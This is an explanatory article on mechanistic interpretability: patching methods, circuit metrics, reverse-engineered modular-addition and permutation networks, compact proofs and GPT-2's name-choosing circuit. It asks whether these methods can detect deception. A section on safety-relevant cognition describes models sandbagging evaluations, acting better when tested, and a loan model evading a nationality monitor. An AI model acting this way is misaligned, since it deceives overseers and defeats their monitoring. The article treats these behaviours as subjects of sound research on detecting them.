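# Can complete reverse engineering of single behaviors scale to deception and planning in AI models?

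## What it means to reverse engineer one behavior completely

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, mainly by examining and altering the numbers inside them. Developers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the algorithms the network learns and usually do not know what those algorithms are. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

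Some researchers try to explain every step behind a single narrow behavior, called the target behavior, such as adding two numbers or ending a sentence with the right name. To reverse engineer it fully, they must identify every part of the model involved, explain what each part computes, and predict what happens when someone changes a part. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that explanations are often incomplete, because researchers can show that one computation contributes to a behavior without knowing how many others do.

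Much of the interest in reverse engineering model behaviors comes from AI safety. A behavioral test can show that a model answered the test questions honestly, but not why. Someone who understood the mechanism might be able to tell an honest model from one that behaves well only when observed. Researchers don't yet know whether methods developed on arithmetic and simple sentences can make this distinction.

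### Inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). These probabilities are computed from raw scores called logits. The model writes a paragraph by running repeatedly, each time with its latest token added to the input.

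At the start of a run the model converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. If h is the vector at one position, a is what the layer's attention heads add and m is what its MLP block adds, then for layer l:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. All the components read from it and add their results back to it. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus a sum of contributions, and a researcher can examine each contribution separately.

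An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, mixes what it reads from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the stream. Heads in the same layer work independently. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It expands the vector there into a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Researchers associate these blocks with transforming information and recalling facts, but have found them harder to understand than heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis for that reason.

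This design makes it natural to draw a transformer as a graph. The heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that can read its output. Because of the shared stream, nearly all later components can. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that much of this research uses, has only 12 layers of 12 heads, but its graph has about 32,000 edges, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). A circuit is the subset of components and connections that researchers think produces the target behavior.

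Heads and blocks are convenient units, but they may not be the right ones, because a single head can respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem at length. Some later studies therefore use features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent a recognizable property. They connect these features in attribution graphs, which show what influenced what on a single prompt.

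### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. In ablation, the simplest method, they set the component's activation (the numbers it outputs) to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and see whether the behavior survives. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied a name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small, used averages because setting activations to zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual one.

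Activation patching is more precise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating a component here could do damage for several reasons, since the activations also carry the information that the text is English and that the sentence states a fact. So the researcher brings in a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the landmark. With the Colosseum prompt as the clean one and the Louvre prompt as the corrupted one, the experiment goes like this:

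1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, where "Paris" comes out ahead.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value, and see how far the output moves back toward "Rome".

A simple formula puts the result on a scale. In the version that *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, uses, Δ is a score for the clean prompt's answer:

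share restored = (Δpatched − Δcorrupted) / (Δclean − Δcorrupted)

Suppose the logit for "Rome" is 4 above the logit for "Paris" in the clean run, 4 below it in the corrupted run, and 2 above it after the patch. The patch restores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75 percent, of the difference between the two runs.

A patch in this direction tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the answer depends on components A and B together, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, while corrupting either one ruins the answer. If A and B are backups for each other, corrupting one has no effect, and restoring one is enough to recover the answer. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss important components.

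The choice of prompts also limits what a patch can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a sentence about which country someone leads. Patching between these prompts locates the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but misses any part that represents "the answer is a country", because that is true of both sentences. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the output could lead to different interpretations.

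### Localization, explanation and testing

Researchers can use patching to find which parts of a model matter for a behavior, but patching alone doesn't show what those parts do. Reports of a "discovered circuit" can leave it unclear whether researchers know what the parts do or only which parts matter.

A hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", illustrates the stages of a study. Localization, the first stage, would find that only one attention head in the first layer and one neuron in the next layer matter. Explanation would add that the head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and that the neuron responds to the two words together by raising the logit for "Prize". Only the explanation gives a reason to expect the neuron to stay inactive on "War and Peace". Testing means checking such predictions, preferably on inputs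 that weren't used to form the explanation.

Programs can now do much of the localization. ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes through the edges of the graph and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. The remaining graph shows how the components connect, but not what each one does. Working that out is still labor-intensive and hard to standardize, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Researchers look at what a component responds to, guess its role, design an experiment to test the guess, and often start over. Most papers present only the final explanation, so readers seldom learn how many guesses failed. Sharkey and colleagues add that the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. A plausible explanation can fit every example the researchers examined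 and still be wrong.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three measures of a circuit, and many later studies have adopted them. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, and let F(X) be the average score on the task when researchers ablate everything outside the set X. The backslash means "without".

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior. The difference between the model's score and the circuit's score, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. Many studies instead report the ratio F(C)/F(M), which is 100 percent when the circuit does as well as the model.

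Completeness means that the researchers haven't missed any parts of the model that contribute to the behavior. If any subset K of the circuit C is removed from both the circuit and the full model M, the two should still perform about equally well. That is, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, where F measures performance on the task.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. For every component v in the circuit C, there should be some set K of other circuit components such that, once K is removed, removing v as well makes a large difference, meaning that |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

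An example in the same paper shows why the sets K are needed. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure perfect faithfulness. But removing C₁ from both the proposed circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, while the model can still do the task with C₂. This difference shows that the proposed circuit is incomplete. If the circuit includes both C₁ and C₂, removing one component of C₁ has no effect because C₂ can still do the task. The component's contribution can be measured only after C₂ is removed. A circuit of 30 components has more than a billion subsets, too many to check, so researchers test only a sample.

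A circuit could score high on all three measures with every label wrong, because the measures only concern which parts belong in the circuit. The scores are also averages over a set of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which standard methods returned one circuit for a mixture of prompts from two tasks, although the model handles the tasks by different mechanisms. Such a circuit can be faithful while merging the two mechanisms. Two other properties to measure are consistency, whether the same parts recur from example to example, and specificity, whether they matter more for this task than for others.

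### Why studies stop at one token

Nearly all of this work concerns behaviors that end in a single predicted token, because these are easier to analyze. One run of the model produces one token, so the graph has a definite end point from which a researcher can trace backward. The score can be the gap between two logits, one for the right answer and one for a plausible wrong answer. Because components add their outputs to the stream, researchers can estimate how much each contributed to that gap. They can also easily produce thousands of prompts from a template and swap one word for another without shifting the positions of the rest. Wang and colleagues also chose their task because a person could write down a short algorithm that solves it, so they knew roughly what a successful explanation would look like.

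These conveniences disappear with longer outputs. A patch that changes the first token also changes the input to every later run, so the patched and unpatched texts soon have little in common. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) also observed that almost all the literature deals with single-token tasks, and sketched two ways to handle longer outputs. One measures a patch's effect on each token separately. The other measures its effect on the probability of the whole sequence, which captures dependencies between tokens but loses detail about individual steps. Neither has become routine, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed behavior that unfolds over many tokens as an unsolved difficulty.

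So the method leaves out anything a model does by writing text and then building on it, such as working through a problem in writing or committing to a claim and then defending it. Sharkey and colleagues call the result "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys where the light is. They argue that researchers chose tasks because they were simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be to reverse engineer.

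### Deceiving, planning and recognizing a test

The behaviors that worry safety researchers were not chosen for ease of study. A model might deliberately do badly on an evaluation of dangerous abilities because it has worked out that a poor score makes its release more likely. It might settle on a goal early in a long task and choose many later actions to serve that goal. Or it might recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Safety-relevant cognition is a loose name for the internal processing behind these behaviors.

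Deception differs from the Colosseum prompt most obviously in length. The evidence for it may be spread across a whole conversation, or across hours of work by a model acting as an agent, and no single token is the deceptive one. Deception probably also takes more steps. Completing "The Colosseum is in" takes little more than looking up a fact and moving it to the right position. A model that deceives someone deliberately has to represent what is true, what the other party believes and what it would gain from a false belief, and then choose its words accordingly.

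The hardest difference may be one of definition. An answer such as "Rome" is right or wrong, but deception is harder to identify. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve something, and show how rarely anyone can apply that label with confidence. They discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications under a reward that favored certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavored applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal something, but it could equally be a habit that training reinforced, without real intent, and they think the habit more likely. Other cases are unclear because the model may be playing a role that the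 prompt assigned, or because the prompt may have changed what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere.

Patching needs a clean prompt that reliably produces the behavior and a corrupted prompt that removes it and changes little else. If researchers cannot tell whether the clean prompt produces deception or a reflex, they do not know which behavior the resulting circuit produces. The loan example also offers some hope, because behavior that looks like scheming may sometimes have a simple trigger that existing methods have a chance of finding.

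### Four questions for every case

A faithfulness score measures only part of how much the study explained. The rest depends on whether the researchers said what each component does and whether their account predicted anything they had not already seen.

Barez and colleagues list researcher time, slow iteration and computing power among the demands of reverse engineering a behavior. Time probably matters more than computing power for a method that has to scale from one behavior to thousands.

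A circuit comes from one model and one set of prompts. The finding is much more useful if it also holds for differently worded inputs, related tasks or the next model. Some newer work, such as *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), starts from one task and then searches for others that use the same parts.

Auditors investigate a model for hidden goals, deception and other unwanted tendencies, often without knowing beforehand which behavior to look for. They can read transcripts, question the model, or train a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations), all of which take less work than finding a full mechanism. Finding the full mechanism is worth the extra work in an audit if it reveals something that those methods miss, or if it resolves a doubt that they raise, such as whether the loan model was hiding something.

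## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. It is well suited to reverse engineering because each question has one right answer, a computer can run the network on every possible input, and the mathematics is well understood. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and reported that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm it learned. Several teams have since reexamined similar networks and found things that earlier accounts had missed or left open.

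### Addition by rotation

The network has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 neurons. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. At first it memorized the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

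The trained network represents numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a sits on a circle at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle k times. The computation has three steps.

1. Each token's starting vector, called its embedding, holds cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

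   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The third step doesn't need to multiply activations together again, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c and can be stored in the weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens for exactly one c between 0 and 112, the correct sum. Sums above 112 wrap around without an extra step, because adding 113 to a number changes its angle by whole turns, which leaves the cosine the same.

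The network does this at several frequencies at once and takes a weighted sum of the cosines to get the logit for c.

### Working out 3 + 5 modulo 7

With a modulus of 7 and k = 1, each step around the circle is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities in step 2 give a cosine of 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and a sine of −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1, which is the correct answer for 3 + 5 modulo 7.

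Step 3 scores all seven candidates. Here are the scores at k = 1, at k = 2, and added together:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but by only 0.38. Adding a second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that come closest at k = 1 score badly at k = 2. Modulo 113, wrong answers can score much closer to the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

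### How well the account fits the network

Tests supported most of the account's predictions about the weights. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of five cosines captured 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits (one for each candidate answer to each pair). When they deleted everything outside the five frequencies from the logits, the loss (the error score that training minimizes) fell by 70 percent, so the deleted part had been slightly hurting performance. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss sharply. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar algorithm in a recurrent network, which has no attention heads.

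Step 2 is the difficult one for a transformer because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the values it receives by its attention weights, and in this network both vary in waves as the inputs change. Two of the four heads computed such products, and the other two only made the original waves larger.

The MLP block was less well understood. Nanda and colleagues showed that a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, and that replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent. But the formulas don't explain how the neurons produce their outputs. Each neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU, and Nanda and colleagues did not explain how a few hundred such operations yield the cosine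 of a sum.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and found a different one, which they called the Pizza, in a network of nearly the same design. They fixed the attention so that every head gave equal weight to the two numbers, which meant the heads could average the two embeddings but not multiply them. The network still learned to add, this time modulo 59.

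A Pizza network works with the midpoint between the two points on the circle. In the example above, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 205.7 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4, so the answer is again 1. The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the center. The midpoint between 0 and 1, for instance, lies at 25.7 degrees, exactly opposite, and doubling brings it to 51.4 degrees as well. The score for each candidate becomes

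|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. It is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other, so for those pairs a single circle barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the two methods apart. They kept one circle of the embedding at a time and deleted the rest. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. In a Clock network, accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula also explained about 99 percent of the variance in the isolated logits, against 75 percent for the Clock formula. Looking only at the embeddings would not have distinguished the methods, because both networks arrange the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that ran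 several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others whose embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves.

It took until December 2024 for someone to explain the MLP block in a Pizza network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, noticed that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, that its wave is shifted by some angle φ, and that the wave in its output weights is shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

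∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs over a full circle. The half angle on the left is the direction of the midpoint, and the full angle on the right is the doubled one. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the actual error from using a finite number of them was only 3 to 5 percent. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a proof of a related result, that a ReLU network with wave-shaped weights and random shifts gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as neurons are added.

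Yip and colleagues' network could not multiply through attention, yet the Clock formula fitted its complete logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. They traced this to a weaker wave in each neuron, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave raises the correct answer's score exactly where the Pizza method is weak, when a and b are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had seen doubled frequencies in the embeddings but judged that they played no significant part in the final predictions.

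In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these seemingly different algorithms are versions of one. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which, for example, you can identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and the sets overlap at the right answer. In the table above, for example, the candidates with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1, and 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2, so only 1 is on both lists. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and networks trained on a wide range of moduli matched this prediction.

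Both views seem right at their own level of detail. The common description predicts how many frequencies a new network will need, but not that deleting all but one circle will make a Pizza network fail on opposite pairs while leaving a Clock network unaffected. Someone who wanted to alter or monitor the network would need to know that kind of detail.

### Two complete explanations of one network

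A similar disagreement arose over a harder task. Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, where every member has an inverse that undoes it. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm for any finite group. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying the matrices for two members gives the matrix for their combination. According to the paper, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the product by the matrix for the inverse of c, and uses the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the score for c. For modular addition the matrices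 are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the earlier algorithm is a special case. In a network trained on S₅, traces from two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance of the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same setup and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the network stored or multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where the "matrix" is a single number. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which are families of rearrangements such as "all those that move object 1 to position 5". In a neuron for this family, the two rearrangements each contribute a number, and these cancel when the combined result belongs to the family, so the neuron fires only when the result is outside it. There are 25 such families, one for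 each pairing of object and position, and knowing which of them a rearrangement belongs to identifies it completely.

Stander and colleagues tested the idea by altering the network in targeted ways. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution should spoil the cancellation, while flipping both should do no harm. Accuracy fell to zero in the first case and did not fall in the second. They also reasoned that ReLU wastes information by discarding negative totals, and when they replaced it with the absolute value, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Finally, they showed that the match between logits and traces could arise from counting shared cosets, without any matrix multiplication.

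Both teams had described their reverse engineering as complete and supported that claim with ablations. Stander and colleagues wrote that even here it is "incredibly difficult" to do this research and be confident of the conclusions.

### Compact proofs

An ablation can show that an explanation is consistent with a network's behavior without showing how much the explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how much is missing. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, without understanding how it works. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation, for example by showing that the network treats a whole class of inputs the same way and then checking one of them. A good explanation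 should therefore yield a short proof that guarantees high accuracy.

For each part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, the researcher substitutes the value that would hurt performance most, rather than the average value used in ordinary ablation. An input counts as correct only if the right answer still gets the highest score. This gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy that holds even if the explanation is wrong, although a bad explanation makes the bound weaker.

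Gross and colleagues tried this on a simpler task than modular addition. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The explanation is short. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to varying degrees. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for five of these strategies. The last column counts the values that the explanation doesn't specify and the proof must take from the network.

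| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention matrix | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Simplify the attention matrix further | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

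The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guaranteed accuracy falls quickly in later proofs, although the networks' actual accuracy doesn't change.

The attention matrix, which is the product of several smaller matrices, shows why. Nearly all of it reflects a single pattern, that larger numbers get more attention. Simplifying the product introduces only a small error. Simplifying each factor separately also introduces small errors, but Gross and colleagues had no explanation for why those errors don't build up when the factors are multiplied. They therefore had to assume in the proof that the errors combine in the worst possible way, which made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many networks there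 is no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If so, the problem gets worse with every layer, and they suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases.

Yip and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Using the integral explanation, they proved that the MLP block's error is at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency, but the actual error is 3 to 5 percent. The bound is loose because they had no efficient way to account for how errors in neighboring rectangles partly cancel. Still, earlier accounts of the block could not support any bound below 100 percent without running every input.

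The method also needs a precise definition of success. Gross and colleagues note that it works for any performance measure someone can specify formally, which is easy for "output the largest number" but so far impossible for "do not deceive".

### Testing the permutation accounts

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to settle much of the dispute over S₅. They trained 100 networks and turned the coset explanation into a proof of minimum accuracy, but the minimum it guaranteed was 0 percent for every network. Although the weights did contain cosets, many sets of weights would fit the coset description, and some of those would produce a network that doesn't work.

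Their own explanation combines the two earlier ones. In the main representation of S₅, each rearrangement of five objects has a matrix that acts on four-dimensional space. The matrix rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in that space in the same way. The network builds its neurons from pairs of these vectors. Each neuron is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. The explanation also accounts for why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common one needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons, while the other needs 100 because its smallest such set has ten vectors.

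The new proof ran about three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The guarantee averaged only 50.4 percent, because it was close to 100 percent for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs. Half of the networks worked in a way nobody had yet described, but their accuracy didn't show this because all the networks solved the task.

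Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. Such interventions can refute an explanation, but passing them is weak support. By contrast, a high guarantee from a compact proof is strong evidence that an explanation is right, while a low one may only mean that the researchers translated a sound idea into a clumsy proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging interpretability research, treats compact proofs as applicable to any explanation of a model's internal causes and credits them with rewarding both accuracy and simplicity. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) extends the permutation task to more complicated rules, such as combining a, b and the inverse of a.

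### What it took and what it gave

These were about the easiest conditions possible for this kind of research. Stander and colleagues list their advantages: access to every input, a small network, a deterministic task and existing mathematical tools. They still found the project "quite challenging". Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual effort, and nearly two years passed between their paper and the explanation of the MLP block. The known mathematics probably helped most. A researcher who knows Fourier analysis can recognize a cosine in a column of weights, but nobody has a comparable list of patterns to look for in a network that is planning or deceiving.

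Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could check how much of the algorithm was already present in saved copies of the network from earlier in training, which they could not have learned by testing the network from outside. They measured the loss with only those frequencies left in the logits, which shows how well the new algorithm works by itself. They also measured the loss on the training data with those frequencies removed, which shows how much the network still depends on memorization.

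For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network only memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the rotation algorithm, while its loss on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came last, when weight decay, which penalizes large weights, removed the memorized answers. A tester who saw only the outputs would have concluded that nothing happened for 8,000 passes before the ability abruptly appeared.

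This is close to what safety researchers want from interpretability, a way to see an ability forming before it appears in behavior. But Nanda and colleagues could define these measurements only after reverse-engineering the trained network, because each network learns its own frequencies. Even with the measurements, they could not predict when the jump would happen.

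## Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object, or person who receives something. Researchers call the task of supplying this name indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues chose it to see whether they could reverse engineer a behavior that a language model had learned from ordinary text, rather than a task that researchers had trained a tiny network to do. They generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56.

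A person could solve the task by noting the names, crossing out any that appear twice and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do something similar, and sorted them into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each word which word came before it |
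| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Make the same link through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names if researchers remove the name movers |

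### How the heads produce "Mary"

An attention head computes a query at its current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. It gives the most weight to positions whose keys match the query, and copies information, called values, from them.

The previous-token heads first add information to the vector at "went", the word after the first "John", that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the induction heads use this information to attend to "went". Earlier research had found that induction heads continue repeated sequences by predicting B after A if B followed A before. In this circuit, their output instead indicates the position of the earlier "John". The duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. The vector at the second "John" now contains the information that this name is a repeat and where it appeared before.

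The remaining steps happen at the final "to". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here John) read that information from the second "John" and add it to the residual stream, where it changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately by multiplying the vectors for many names by each head's weights. For all three name movers, the input name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

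What the S-inhibition heads pass on could be the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (the position of the first "John"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the two names in the opening clause, for example, reverses the position information but leaves the repeated name the same. Both kinds of information mattered, and the results roughly fitted a simple sum:

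logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when the information is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 when the name is unrelated. Reversing only the position made the model answer "John". Adding words to the start of the sentence made no difference, so the position seems to be relative, something like "seven words back".

### Path patching

Replacing the whole output of a head shows that the head matters, but not which later component used the output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. To find out whether some head affects the answer through the name movers' queries, they would:

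1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original again with this head's output taken from the three-name sentence and every other head fixed at its original output, and record the queries the name movers would compute.
3. Run the original once more, inserting only those queries and letting everything after them respond normally.

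If the logit difference falls, the head affects the answer through that route. MLP blocks recompute their outputs along the way, so a route can pass through them but not through other heads.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward. Patching heads' direct connections to the logits hurt the answer for three heads, the name movers, and improved it for two others, the negative name movers. Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Tracing the S-inhibition heads' values led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and tracing the induction heads' keys led them to the previous-token heads. At each stage they also examined where the new heads attended and ran experiments to test their guesses about what the heads did.

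### Scores and admitted gaps

With everything outside the circuit set to average values, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's 3.56. This 87 percent is the faithfulness score most often quoted for the circuit. However, a simpler circuit with half the heads and no negative or backup name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the simpler circuit.

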